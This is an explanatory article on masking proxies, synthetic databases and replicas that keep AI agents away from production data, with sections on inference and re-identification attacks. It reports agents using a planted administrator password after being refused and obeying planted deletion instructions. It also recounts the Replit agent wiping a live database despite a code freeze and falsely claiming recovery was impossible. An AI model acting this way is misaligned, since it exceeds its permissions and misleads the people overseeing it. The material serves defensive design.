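# Masked, synthetic and copied data environments for AI agents

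## Why should an AI agent work without direct access to production data?

Masked, synthetic and copied data environments give an AI agent a stand-in for an organisation's live data. An agent here is a language model that uses tools to query databases, run shell commands and call other services, then reads the results and picks its next step. Companies use agents to write and repair software and to answer questions about their records, and most of that work goes better with realistic data.

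Production is the live systems and data that real users depend on. Engineers have long tested changes first in staging, a separate environment set up like production. This precaution is more important with agents because they act fast, often with nobody checking each step, and because the model usually runs on another company's servers. A substitute environment is any setup that gives the agent masked, synthetic or copied data instead of direct access to production.

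### A small example

Imagine an online shop with a table of customers:

| id | name | email | postcode | birth date | sex | plan | notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | Ruth Okafor | ruth.okafor@example.com | 90412 | 1987-03-14 | F | premium | Charged twice in May. Ring her husband Ben at the clinic. |
| 1042 | Tom Hale | tom.hale@example.com | 90415 | 1962-11-02 | M | basic | |

A second table holds their orders:

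| order id | customer id | date | item | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7003 | 1041 | 2026-05-09 | desk lamp | 48.00 |
| 7004 | 1041 | 2026-05-09 | desk lamp | 48.00 |
| 7005 | 1042 | 2026-05-11 | blood pressure monitor | 65.00 |

The name and the email address are direct identifiers, since either one identifies a person by itself. Postcode, birth date and sex are quasi-identifiers. Many people share each value, but the combination may fit only one of them, so anyone with a named list containing the same three columns could work out whose row it is, even with the name removed. This is called re-identification. The notes column is harder to classify because it can contain anything a member of staff typed, including, here, a relative's name and workplace. The orders table has no names, but it links Tom Hale to a medical device through the customer id. Any substitute data must preserve the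 link between the tables, so if 1041 becomes 88 in one, it must become 88 in the other for the orders to still match their customer.

### How data reaches an agent

Suppose a support engineer asks an agent why customer 1041 paid twice. The program that runs the model sends it the question and a description of the available tools. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request that might contain a query for all orders with that customer id. Because the model cannot open a database connection itself, the program does so with a credential, such as a password or an access token, and the database returns whatever that credential permits. The program then copies the rows into the model's context, the text the model reads before producing its next output, and the cycle repeats. Many products now make this connection through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking language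 models to outside platforms. Supabase, a database provider, offers an MCP server that lets an assistant query a user's projects on the user's behalf.

An agent can reach whatever its credentials allow, however narrow the question it was given. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "ambient authority" for credentials and permissions that are automatically available where an agent runs. A token left in a configuration file counts, even if its owner created it for some other job. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, planted an administrator's password in an application table and gave agents accounts with restricted permissions. The password appeared in a tool result in 106 trials, and the agents used it in 24 of them, mostly after the database had refused a change under their own account. Kaya and colleagues tested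 only small open-weight models, so the rate may not carry over to stronger ones, but the password was valid regardless of which model used it.

Once an agent reads production rows into its context, the data in them spreads beyond its final answer. With a chatbot, a company could filter only the final answer. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, argue that agents remove this single checkpoint, because sensitive values also travel in the queries, the returned rows, the arguments of later tool calls, the agent's stored memory and its messages to other agents. An agent that reads the whole customers table to find Ruth Okafor also reads Tom Hale's birth date, even if its answer is one sentence about a desk lamp. Anyone who can read the logs of that session can read the birth date as well.

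The company that runs the model holds one of the copies. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, sends all user prompts and model outputs over the network. Anthropic keeps this data for 30 days under standard commercial terms. It also keeps data from consumer accounts for 30 days, or for five years if the user allows training on it. Claude Code may also store sessions on the user's machine, for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic offers some enterprise customers zero data retention, under which it does not store prompts and responses after replying, except to comply with law or combat misuse. The standard enterprise plan does not include this. Even with zero data retention, the data leaves the customer's systems for processing.

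### Disclosure and damage

An agent that can read production data can disclose personal data to people or companies with no right to it. If it can also write to production, it can delete or corrupt records that real users depend on. A good backup can reverse a deletion, but not a disclosure. When Kaya and colleagues ran scripted mistakes against four relational databases, the vendors' own minimum backup recipes undid every loss of the rows the researchers were tracking.

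An agent with read-only access to production data can still leak it through prompt injection, in which somebody plants text in the data and the model follows it as an instruction. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* notes that most people worry about a model deleting or modifying their data, which is why the company introduced a read-only mode, but it names prompt injection as the number one concern even in that mode. The notes column of the customers table would be a natural place to plant an instruction, since it contains customers' own words. The instruction could tell the model to copy other customers' rows into a reply, which requires no write access to the database.

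An agent that can write to production data can damage it by following instructions planted in the data it reads. Kaya and colleagues placed a support note in their test shop that told "automated assistants" to delete every cancelled order and not mention it. The agents were asked only to summarise recent notes. On the four SQL databases where agents usually managed to open the note, those that read it carried out the deletion 35 to 48 percent of the time.

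Restricting an agent's permissions only sometimes prevents data loss. Security engineers recommend least privilege, which means giving an account only the permissions its job requires. On two of the nine systems in the study, restricted accounts eliminated the loss of original records because they blocked the commands that had caused it. On PostgreSQL, a widely used relational database, agents permanently destroyed original records in 21 of 432 trials with the default account and in 21 of 432 with the restricted one. The restricted account could still delete and update individual rows, which an agent must do to maintain a shop's orders.

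### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, a platform whose AI agent writes software from users' plain-language descriptions. After nine days the agent deleted the application's production database. SaaStr put the loss at 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. The platform did not enforce the freeze, which existed only as text in the conversation. The agent's development session was connected to live data because Replit applications then used one database for both testing and real users. SaaStr admitted that it had never suspected this.

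The agent then stated that recovery was impossible. This was false, and Lemkin got the data back. SaaStr described the episode as attempted concealment. Fortune reported both that reading and a milder one, in which Lemkin believed that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. SaaStr's list of causes supports the second possibility, since it includes the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation on backups. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" when queries came back empty. A model produces such an explanation afterwards, in response to a question, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, and the shared database is a much better-supported cause.

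Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced changes including automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported the separation as a beta release that month. SaaStr welcomed the separation but doubted that a planning mode amounted to an enforceable freeze.

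Replit now gives every application two databases with separate connection settings, and the agent cannot modify the production one. For most applications, it can still read production data through a read replica, a read-only copy that is kept up to date. The fix, which followed a deletion, therefore stops the agent from deleting production data directly but leaves the risk of disclosure about the same. The agent can also still affect production indirectly, because when a user publishes, Replit applies the structural changes the agent made in development, such as removed columns, to the live database. Replit first flags changes that could remove data and asks for approval.

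### The Grigorev deletion

Alexey Grigorev lost a live database in February 2026, although his AI agent had not disobeyed any order. His account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published in the newsletter alexeyondata, describes how he spent an evening moving a small website to Amazon's cloud with Claude Code and Terraform. Terraform creates and removes cloud infrastructure and records what it has built in a state file. The agent advised keeping the new site separate from the Terraform set-up that already ran the DataTalks.Club course platform, but Grigorev combined them, which would save perhaps five to ten dollars a month.

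The steps that followed each looked reasonable:

1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore found no record of existing infrastructure and began to create everything again.
2. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the run and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. Meanwhile Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder across. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the live course platform.
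4. The agent proposed the command `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to finish. Grigorev let it run, and it removed everything in the state file.

The deletion removed the database, the network, the surrounding servers and the automated snapshots. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that was not visible from Grigorev's account and used it to restore the database 24 hours after the deletion.

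In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), Grigorev accepted the blame and hoped that others would build the missing safeguards into their own work. Claude Code has settings that make it ask before it acts, but they help only if the person can judge the request. Grigorev read the agent's destructive proposal that evening and found it logical. Grigorev has since stopped agents from running any Terraform commands, turned on deletion protection, and moved some backups outside Terraform's control. An automated job now restores the latest backup into a fresh database every night to check that it works.

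Kaya and colleagues compared these two cases with a third, the deletion of the software company PocketOS's live data in April 2026. They found that in all three, instructions did not stop the agent, and the data survived because of a layer the agent could not reach. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners recommend that organisations start agents on low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and not grant them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. According to TechInformed, six agencies from five countries are behind that guidance. An agent looking for a fault in the orders table still needs some order data to work with.

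### Three substitutes

Three kinds of substitute can supply them. A masking proxy is a program between the agent and the data source that removes, replaces or coarsens sensitive values as they pass through. A synthetic database holds generated records in place of real ones. A replica is an isolated copy of a real database or service. Unlike the read replica that Replit's agent consults, it accepts changes, which stay in the copy.

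| Substitute | Does real data reach the agent? | Can the agent write? | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking proxy | Yes, apart from the values the proxy catches | Only if the proxy lets writes through, and they then change the real source | Whatever the masked values would have revealed about the problem |
| Synthetic database | No real rows, though real records may have shaped the generated ones | Yes, with no effect on production | Oddities of the real data that nobody thought to generate |
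| Replica | Yes, all of it, unless someone masks the copy first | Yes, and the changes stay in the copy | Events since the copy was made, live traffic and connections to other services |

A masking proxy mainly protects against disclosure of sensitive data, and a replica mainly protects against damage to production data. A synthetic database protects against both but is less realistic. Teams can combine these methods, for instance by masking a replica before the agent sees it.

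Ruth Okafor's double charge shows the drawback of each choice. Suppose she has a second account under the same email address with a capital R, and the billing program charges both. A masking proxy that gives every distinct spelling its own invented address makes the accounts look like they belong to different people, which hides the fault. A synthetic database contains the fault only if its builder already suspected it. A replica certainly contains the fault, but it also contains every other customer's birth date and medical purchases. Lahjouji and Colaco describe the general problem that a transformation strong enough to protect the data may also break the task.

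A substitute's fidelity is how closely it matches production in the respects that matter to the task. A successful test proves more when the match is closer, but a closer match may also disclose more. A substitute can match production's column types, table sizes and links between tables while revealing little about anybody. Unusual records are harder to reproduce safely, because the peculiarity that triggers a fault is often the same one that singles out a person.

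## How does a masking proxy work, and what does the agent still learn?

An agent that looks up Ruth Okafor through a masking proxy receives her real orders, dates and totals under an invented name. How well this protects her depends partly on how the proxy replaces each value and partly on what the agent can work out from the values left unchanged.

### One query through the proxy

Suppose the support agent from the earlier example needs the record of customer 1041:

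1. The agent sends its query to the proxy with a token that only the proxy accepts. The agent has no password for the database.
2. The proxy checks which tables and columns the token allows, then forwards the query over its own connection, using its own password.
3. The database returns Ruth's real row to the proxy.
4. The proxy looks up the rule for each column. The email column can have a fixed rule. For the free text in the notes column, the proxy runs a detector to find names, addresses and numbers.
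5. The proxy replaces what it has found and passes the row to the agent.
6. The proxy logs the exchange.

Bytebase's *BigQuery Dynamic Data Masking* lists what one commercial gateway logs for each query: the user, the network address, the SQL statement, the number of rows, the masked columns and the rule that matched. A company can use this log to check what an agent received. The log can also become another copy of private data, because if an agent searches for ruth.okafor@example.com, the logged statement contains that address.

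A proxy protects only the traffic that passes through it. Programs that connect directly to BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, bypass Bytebase's masking, and an agent that found a database password in a configuration file could do the same. The network should block direct connections from the agent's machine. Passwords can also appear in the data itself. Kaya and colleagues planted the administrator's password in an ordinary application table, and a proxy would have returned it unless a rule or detector caught it.

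Many databases can mask results without a separate proxy. Google Cloud's *Introduction to data masking* explains that in BigQuery, a column's masking rule depends on the role of the account running the query, so accountants might see full tax numbers, analysts masked ones and sales staff none. An agent's account can have the same view as the analysts. Microsoft's *Dynamic data masking* says that administrators always see the real values in SQL Server. An agent that uses an administrator's account therefore gets no masking.

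### Masking a stored copy once

A proxy masks data dynamically, changing the sensitive values in each query result but not in the database itself. Static masking overwrites those values in a copy of the database, and the agent is given the copy. PostgreSQL Anonymizer, an extension for PostgreSQL, supports both dynamic and static masking.

Static masking overwrites the sensitive values in a copy, so no query on that copy can retrieve them. Dynamic masking leaves the values in place, where a missing rule or an account with too many permissions can expose them. MadhumitaTripathyMSFT (2026), in *Dynamic Data Masking*, a post on Microsoft's Azure SQL blog, warns that backups and exports may contain unmasked values, depending on permissions. However, a static copy goes out of date. If Ruth complains this morning about a new charge, last week's copy does not contain it.

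Writing data through a dynamic mask is riskier than writing to a static copy, because mistakes change the live table. Microsoft points out that masking a column does not stop an account from updating it. Suppose an agent reads Ruth's row with her email address masked as rXXX@XXXX.com, changes her plan to basic and writes the whole row back. The masked address replaces the real one in the live table, and the shop can no longer email her.

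### Five ways to mask the customers table

A surrogate value is the placeholder or invented value that replaces a sensitive one. Masking methods differ in how they select it, and this determines which operations still work on the masked column.

**Redaction** removes the value or puts the same filler in every row. Google Cloud rates it as the safest of its options because nothing about the original remains. But a filler can mislead an agent that doesn't know about the mask. SQL Server's default mask turns every date into 1 January 1900, and BigQuery's turns it into 1 January 1970, so the agent may report that all the shop's customers have the same birthday.

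**Random surrogates** are invented values with no fixed connection to the original. Ruth might appear as Dana Weiss in one answer and Maria Lund in the next. BigQuery offers an intermediate option called random hash, which uses a new secret random value for each query, so equal inputs give equal outputs within one query but not across two. Agents usually work in many small queries, and an agent that read the customers in one query and the orders in another could not match them on a column masked this way.

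A **keyed surrogate** is *F*(*k*, *v*), where *v* is the real value, *k* is a secret key, and *F* is a function that nobody can compute without the key. The same value always gets the same surrogate, so customer 1041 becomes 88 in both tables, today and next week.

The key matters because without it an attacker could work out some masked values by guessing. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns any text into a fixed-length string. Nobody can reverse the process, but anyone can hash a text of their own. There are only 100,000 five-digit postcodes, so an attacker can hash them all and look up any masked postcode in the list. For this reason, Google Cloud rates plain SHA-256 as moderate protection. It rates a version that uses a consistent secret as high, provided that the secret isn't revealed.

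**Format-preserving encryption** turns a value into another of the same format, such as a five-digit postcode into another five-digit number. Anyone with the key can reverse it. Software that expects five digits keeps working, although the new number may not be a real postcode. Card numbers are harder to encrypt this way because their last digit is a checksum calculated from the others. If the method encrypts all sixteen digits, about nine in ten results fail the check.

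**Coarsening** replaces an exact value with a broader one. An example in PostgreSQL Anonymizer's *Masking Views* turns postcodes into ranges of a thousand and birth dates into decades. BigQuery cuts a date to its year but keeps the date format, so 14 March 1987 becomes 1 January 1987. If an agent tested the shop's birthday vouchers on that column, they would all be sent on 1 January.

| Method | What Ruth's row might show | Joins | Sorting | Format checks | Arithmetic |
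|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Blank name and email, born 1900-01-01 | No | No | Blank fields fail | No |
| Random surrogates | Dana Weiss, and somebody else next time | Within one query at most | No | Pass if the invented values look valid | No |
| Keyed surrogates | Dana Weiss every time | Yes | No | Pass if the invented values look valid | No |
| Format-preserving encryption | Postcode 27368 every time | Yes | No | Length and digits pass, checksums usually fail | No |
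| Coarsening | Postcode 90000–90999, born in the 1980s | No, too many rows match | Roughly | Ranges fail, shortened dates pass | Approximate |

No single method in the table suits every column, so a sensible policy mixes them. For the question about the double charge, the proxy could replace ids, names and emails with keyed surrogates, coarsen the birth date, and leave order dates and totals unchanged. The agent could then match orders to customers and add up what each customer paid.

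Even this policy would hide the fault if Ruth had two accounts whose addresses differed only in a capital R. The proxy could convert all addresses to lower case before masking them, and the agent would then see two accounts with the same address. It could find the duplicate but not the capital letter that allowed it, and somebody must know about that letter to repair the fault.

### What queries reveal about masked values

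Some databases mask only the result of a query and run its filters on the real data. Microsoft illustrates this with a salary column whose mask shows every salary as 0. A user asks for employees who earn more than 99,999 and less than 100,001. The query returns two names, each with a salary of 0, but the user can infer that both people earn about 100,000.

An agent could find Ruth's birth date the same way, by asking whether customer 1041 was born before a certain day and halving the remaining range after each answer. A century contains about 36,500 days, so sixteen questions are always enough. Microsoft recommends result-only masking to prevent accidental exposure but warns that it does not stop users who can write their own queries. Data agents can write their own queries, and they can also learn masked information unintentionally. An agent that filters customers by age for a routine report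 learns something about each customer's age from the filter.

Snowflake, another data warehouse, takes the opposite approach. Snowflake's *Understanding Column-level Security* explains that, to prevent this kind of inference, the mask applies wherever a query mentions the column, including in filters, joins, sorting and grouping. But this also breaks ordinary queries. If the agent searches for ruth.okafora@example.com, the database compares that address with asterisks and finds no match. If the agent joins two tables on email and both columns contain the same asterisks, every row matches every other row, so two tables of a thousand customers each produce a million pairs. *Data policies*, the documentation for the data-access product Immuta, states that Immuta blocks joins on columns masked with a constant when the data is on Databricks. A blocked join is easier for an agent to handle than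 a million false matches, because the agent can see from the error message that something is wrong.

A proxy with keyed surrogates can avoid the problem by translating the query as well as the answer. It replaces Ruth's address in the filter with its surrogate and searches the masked column for that surrogate. But surrogates that repeat reveal how often each value occurs. In Snowflake's example, analysts can count patients by diagnosis without seeing the diagnoses, because each diagnosis always has the same token. Anyone who knows which illness is most common can guess what the most frequent token stands for. Google Cloud lists such statistical analysis among the weaknesses of its deterministic hashes. A keyed hash has the same weakness, because the key hides the values but not their frequencies.

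### Names in free text

The column rules can't pick out the private words in a sentence such as "Ring her husband Ben at the clinic". A proxy can blank the whole notes column, which would also hide "Charged twice in May", or it can rely on a detector to find the private words.

How well a detector works depends heavily on the text. *BodhiPromptShield* (Ma, Wu and Yan, 2026) compared several detectors on two public collections. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for finding personal data, left 52.2% of the identifiers readable in 300 documents full of varied personal details, but only 8.9% in 493 records of agents at work, which contained mostly names and email addresses in regular forms. A detector trained for the purpose left only 7.4% and 1.8% readable, but it kept 80% and 75% of the non-sensitive words, compared with Presidio's 97% and 93%. The lost words might include clues that an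 agent needs to find a fault.

Unusual spelling also defeats detectors. Ma and colleagues inserted invisible characters into words that their simplest detector had previously caught, and it missed 99.7% of them. The trained detector withstood most of these changes but missed 28.2% of the items when digits were spelled out as words. Customers can do this innocently, for example by writing "oh seven nine" in a complaint.

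### Masking the rest of the run

Masking the rows is not enough if private data also enters through the user's request or returns through a tool. In a simple reference agent without protection, Ma and colleagues found 48.7% of the sensitive items in the search queries, 74.8% in the tool calls and all of them in memory, because memory kept nearly the full text.

BodhiPromptShield is a layer that masks text before the agent can copy it. It replaces each sensitive item it finds with a labelled placeholder such as PERSON_1, a vaguer description, or a random token. A table the agent can't access records which token stands for which value. When an approved tool needs the real value, the layer puts it back. For example, if the agent must email Ruth about her refund, its plan, memory and draft contain EMAIL_1, and the layer inserts her address only when the message is sent to the mail server.

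Ma and colleagues tested this with an open-weight model of 32 billion parameters on 200 tasks from PrivacyLens, a benchmark in which an agent handles material that contains secrets. Without masking, 13.7% of exact identifiers reached the agent's final action. With placeholders or invented values, the share fell to 2.1–3.1%. The choice of detector hardly mattered, as placeholders gave 2.8% with Presidio and 3.1% with the trained detector. The vaguer descriptions gave almost no protection, at 12.9%, because they often still contained the specific name.

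The timing of restoration also matters. When the layer restored values early, while the agent was still planning, 51.0% of protected values were readable in the text it released to the agent. When it waited for the approved tool call, the figure was 1.6%. That gap follows almost directly from the design, because early restoration puts the values back into that text. A fairer comparison is the share of identifiers the agent itself wrote out before the final restoration, which was 2.7% under late restoration and 4.8% under early restoration. A second agent from another model family showed a similar gap. Helpfulness was about equal, at 2.26 out of 3 for late restoration and 2.15 for early. Ma and colleagues describe the difference as a small loss from waiting, although their table gives waiting the higher score.

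A proxy that restores real values in replies also has to keep them out of the conversation history it sends to the model. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026), built for chat assistants, replaces private details with realistic fake ones on the user's own machine and restores the real ones in the reply. It keeps two histories, one with the real details for the user and one with the fake details for the model. With a single history, the restored reply would go back to the model in the next turn and reveal the private details.

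Putting values back is also hard because a model may shorten or rephrase a surrogate. If the invented name is Ashley Wise and the model writes only "Ashley", the program has to search for part of the name. If it always did this, it would also replace the "Ashley" in "Ashley County" with the user's first name. SurrogateShield therefore searches for parts of a name only when it has not found the full name.

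An attacker can exploit restoration. For example, an attacker could plant an instruction in a customer's note to send EMAIL_1 to a stranger, and a poorly designed layer would insert the real address on the way out. Ma and colleagues tested this with 74 combinations of a task and a planted instruction. The attack succeeded 74.3% of the time without masking, 68.9% with unrestricted restoration, and 63.5% when the layer restored values only for recipients that the user had named. With so few cases, those differences could be chance. An agent can still obey a planted instruction when data is masked, but the attacker often receives only a placeholder.

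### Trimming what the agent sends to tools

*ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) lets the model read real values, then cuts down what it passes to outside services. Li and Xu gave three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B) twenty everyday requests that contained personal details. Between 81% and 88% of the tool calls included private information that the tool did not need. When asked to email a manager about a day off, all three models mentioned the user's panic attacks. Explicit instructions to protect privacy reduced the rate to 36% for GPT-4o but only to 76% for Llama.

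The program checks each argument against the tool's own description of what it requires, then deletes it, makes it vaguer, shortens it or substitutes an invented value. Li and Xu score the exposure in a call by adding up

privacy cost = sensitivity × exposure × necessity

over every private item detected. Sensitivity runs from 1 to 4. Exposure runs from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company without a contract. Necessity is 0 if the tool needs the field and 1 if it does not. A weather request that names a cancer hospital, its street and its postcode scores 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. Reduced to "New York, NY", it scores 0 and still gets the right forecast.

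On 307 calls by live models, this privacy cost fell by 81.2% to 92.0%, counting only what the program detected. Its standard patterns found fewer than half of the direct identifiers, and adding a name detector raised that to 74%. The score also treats the body of an email as necessary, so the panic attacks would count as zero. To catch such details, an optional step asks GPT-4o whether each one belongs in the message. That shows the private text to a language model again, which matters if the aim is to keep it from the model's provider. ToolMinimize aims instead to protect the user from the weather service and the calendar company, and Li and Xu explicitly leave a malicious model provider out of scope.

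### What masking costs the task

An agent that knows the structure of the tables can often write a correct query without seeing any rows. *MaskSQL* (Abedini, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2025) hides the structure too. A small model on the user's computer replaces table names, column names and values with symbols. For the shop, "How many premium customers live in 90412?" might become "How many V1 T1 live in V2?", with a note on which column each value belongs to. A powerful remote model writes the query in symbols, and the local program translates the query back and runs it.

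The system answered 55.7% of 300 difficult database questions correctly, 20 points below the 75.7% that GPT-4.1 reached with nothing masked. When the system masked only names, occupations and places, it reached 62.7%. The 20-point loss is large, but a company that must keep its data in-house has to compare the system with what it could run itself, and the best system that used only a small local model reached 50.7%.

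The masking was also incomplete. The strict setting masked 61.4% of the sensitive words in the questions, and GPT-4.1 could guess about a quarter of those from context. If the guesses were spread evenly, more than half of the sensitive words were readable or recoverable. Abedini and colleagues therefore measured the performance lost to partial masking.

The four systems were tested on such different work that their results do not form a ranking:

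| Study | Tested on | Result without masking | Result with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abedini and colleagues | 300 hard database questions, GPT-4.1 with a small local model | 75.7% correct | 55.7% correct |
| Ma and colleagues | 200 agent tasks, 32-billion-parameter open-weight model | Helpfulness 2.42 out of 3 | 2.21 with placeholders from the trained detector, 1.69 with invented values |
| Li and Xu | 20 scenarios with imitation services | The comparison standard | 16 of 20 gave an equivalent result |
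| Jathanna | 1,124 synthetic chat questions | Not measured | Task success not measured |

Li and Xu also report 100% task validity, which means only that the rewritten arguments had the right form and kept the required fields. When they ran twenty scenarios, four failed, all of them map requests in which the program had removed the destination address, which a route planner needs even when it is private.

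The largest disagreement is over whether to replace real values with realistic surrogates, which are invented values, or with placeholders. Jathanna argues that an invented name serves a model better because the sentence still reads naturally. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, questions with invented values scored 94.85% against the originals, and questions with Presidio's placeholders scored 81.59%. But Jathanna did not measure the quality of the answers. Ma and colleagues measured the agent's final action and found that placeholders worked better. Invented values lowered helpfulness by 0.73 points because the agent acted on the false details as if they were true, while placeholders from the trained detector lowered it by 0.21.

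The second result should matter more for agents. A chat assistant drafting a letter needs only a name that fits the sentence, but an agent that looks up an invented name such as Ashley Wise in another system will find nobody, or a different customer who really has that name. With a placeholder such as PERSON_1, the agent can at least see that a value is missing. The evidence is thin, since Ma and colleagues tested their own reconstruction of a system that uses invented values, and nobody has run SurrogateShield itself on agent tasks.

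SurrogateShield's leakage results also call for caution. Jathanna found no leaked values in 1,124 questions, but a language model had written the questions, and Jathanna had tuned some of the detector's thresholds on them. The test counted a leak only if the complete original value appeared word for word, so it would have missed half an address. In a separate trial, a model that knew about the masking tried to recover 196 hidden values. It recovered three of those replaced with placeholders and none of those replaced with invented values.

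### What a reader can still infer

A reader may still learn a private fact after every identifier has been masked. If the note becomes "Ring her husband PERSON_2 at the clinic", the reader still learns that the customer is married and that her husband can be reached at a clinic. Ma and colleagues showed people a masked text and one private fact, and asked whether a reader would learn that fact or confidently infer it. The answer was yes for every fact without masking and for 24% to 53% of the facts with it, depending on the method.

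The lowest figure came from the simplest detector, which also deleted 30% to 40% of the harmless text, so some of its apparent success may come from leaving less to read. With only 17 items for each method and 102 in all, the true rate behind the 24% could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 47%. One of the researchers rated the texts without knowing which method had produced each one. A second person from outside the team rated all the items independently and agreed on 87%.

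A language model given the same job agreed poorly with those raters, scoring 0.09 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. It rated most facts as inferable regardless of the masking method. The best of three other models scored 0.49. A company that uses a model to check its masking could therefore get a confident but wrong answer.

Ma and colleagues also tested how well a model could recover values that their strongest detector had removed. For each value, the attacking model chose from four candidates of the same kind. It was right 64% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Larger models did little better than small ones, so inferring the values from the surrounding text apparently took little reasoning. Choosing from four candidates is easier than an open guess, but an attacker with a customer list or staff directory would also have candidates to choose from.

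After the proxy has replaced Tom Hale's name and id and made his birth date less precise, the agent can still see from the shop's orders that a man born in the 1960s bought a blood pressure monitor on 11 May. Anyone who already knows about one of Tom's purchases may be able to work out that the record is his.

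## Can people be identified from masked data?

Someone who has the masked customers table and a list of named people can often match names to rows by comparing the columns that both contain. Keeping the key secret does not protect against this linkage attack, because the attack does not reverse the mask. Jathanna's trial, in which a model recovered no real values from invented ones, is therefore not evidence that linkage would fail.

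### A linkage attack on the customers table

Suppose the proxy has replaced the ids, names and emails but left the other columns unchanged:

| id | postcode | birth date | sex | plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 90412 | 1987-03-14 | F | premium |
| 91 | 90415 | 1962-11-02 | M | basic |

The attacker also has the membership list of a local sports club:

| name | postcode | birth date | sex |
|---|---|---|---|
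| Ruth Okafor | 90412 | 1987-03-14 | F |
| Ines Duarte | 90412 | 1991-06-30 | F |
| Tom Hale | 90415 | 1962-11-02 | M |

Ruth is the only club member who matches customer 88 in all three columns, so the attacker identifies customer 88 as Ruth, and customer 91 as Tom in the same way. The orders table uses the same surrogate ids, so one match is enough to find everything a customer has bought. The attacker looks up both ids and learns that Tom bought a blood pressure monitor.

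The match could still be wrong. Another woman in 90412 might have Ruth's birth date without belonging to the club, and the row could be hers. The attacker's confidence depends on how many people share each combination of values.

### How many people share a birth date?

Imagine a postcode with 10,000 residents, half of them men and half women, whose birth dates spread evenly over 80 years. There are 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 possible combinations of birth date and sex. The chance that none of the other 9,999 residents has the same combination as Ruth is

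(1 − 1/58,400)^9,999 ≈ 0.84

so about 84% of residents have a combination to themselves. Coarsening the date lowers that share quickly:

| What the table shows | Possible combinations | Average number of people in each | Share of people who are unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full birth date and sex | 58,400 | 0.17 | 84% |
| Birth month, year and sex | 1,920 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Birth year and sex | 160 | 62 | Almost none |
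| Birth decade and sex | 16 | 625 | Almost none |

Populations are not spread evenly, so some people stand out even in coarse data. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) describes a Chicago postcode that was mainly a retirement community. Fewer than twelve people under 65 lived there, so a birth decade might be enough to identify one of them.

Sweeney used 1990 census figures to estimate that 87% of people in the United States probably had a unique combination of five-digit postcode, sex and date of birth. The share was 53% with town instead of postcode, and 18% with county. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the postcode estimate with the 2000 census and got 63%, a large correction that still leaves most people unique.

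Lists of named people to match against masked data were cheap. Sweeney paid twenty dollars for the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, which included names, addresses, postcodes, birth dates and sexes. According to AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, Sweeney used such a list to find the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of the state. Members of Sweeney's laboratory later put names to profiles in the Personal Genome Project, a public collection of health and genetic data, and 84–97% of the names they assigned were correct. Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* accepts that this work is important but disputes that it discredits de-identification in general. The table above partly supports that reply, since a shop that publishes only birth years removes most of this particular risk.

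### Hiding each person in a group

A table is *k*-anonymous if every person in it has the same quasi-identifiers as at least *k* − 1 others. To make the customers table 4-anonymous, the shop could coarsen postcodes and birth dates until every combination applied to at least four customers. Tom's entry in the sports club's list would then match at least four rows instead of one.

This may not hide what Tom bought. If all four men in his group bought a blood pressure monitor, anyone who knows that Tom is a customer learns what he bought without knowing which row is his. *Disclosure Risk from Homogeneity Attack in Differentially Private Frequency Distribution* (2021) calls this a homogeneity attack. A stricter rule, ℓ-diversity, requires at least ℓ different sensitive values in each group. But if two of the men bought blood pressure monitors and the other two bought heart-rate monitors, the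 group satisfies the rule for ℓ = 2, yet the purchases still suggest that Tom worries about his heart.

The way a program forms the groups can also reveal information. Suppose it needs groups of two, coarsens no more than necessary, and publishes two women as "born in the 1980s". If both had been born in 1987, it would have published the year, so anyone who knows that one of them was born in 1987 can rule out that year for the other. Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, proved that every program that coarsens no more than necessary is open to attacks that undo some of the coarsening. On one kind of clustered data, the attack fully recovered a constant fraction of the records with high probability, even if the publisher treated every column as a quasi-identifier. Some real tables may be less exposed, but the protection depends on how the data are distributed, which publishers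 rarely check.

Deciding which columns to coarsen is harder. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) notes that in children's cancer records, a named specialist hospital, a rare diagnosis and a treatment date can together identify a patient even after every standard identifier has been removed. A shop could just as easily overlook a combination of columns in its orders table that identifies a customer.

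### Purchases as identifiers

Netflix once published the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that somebody who knew two to eight of a subscriber's ratings, and their dates to within two weeks, could often find that person's full record, even if some of the known ratings were wrong. The program scored every record by how well it fitted the known ratings. Using reviews posted on the Internet Movie Database, Narayanan and Shmatikov found the Netflix records of known users and inferred their apparent political views.

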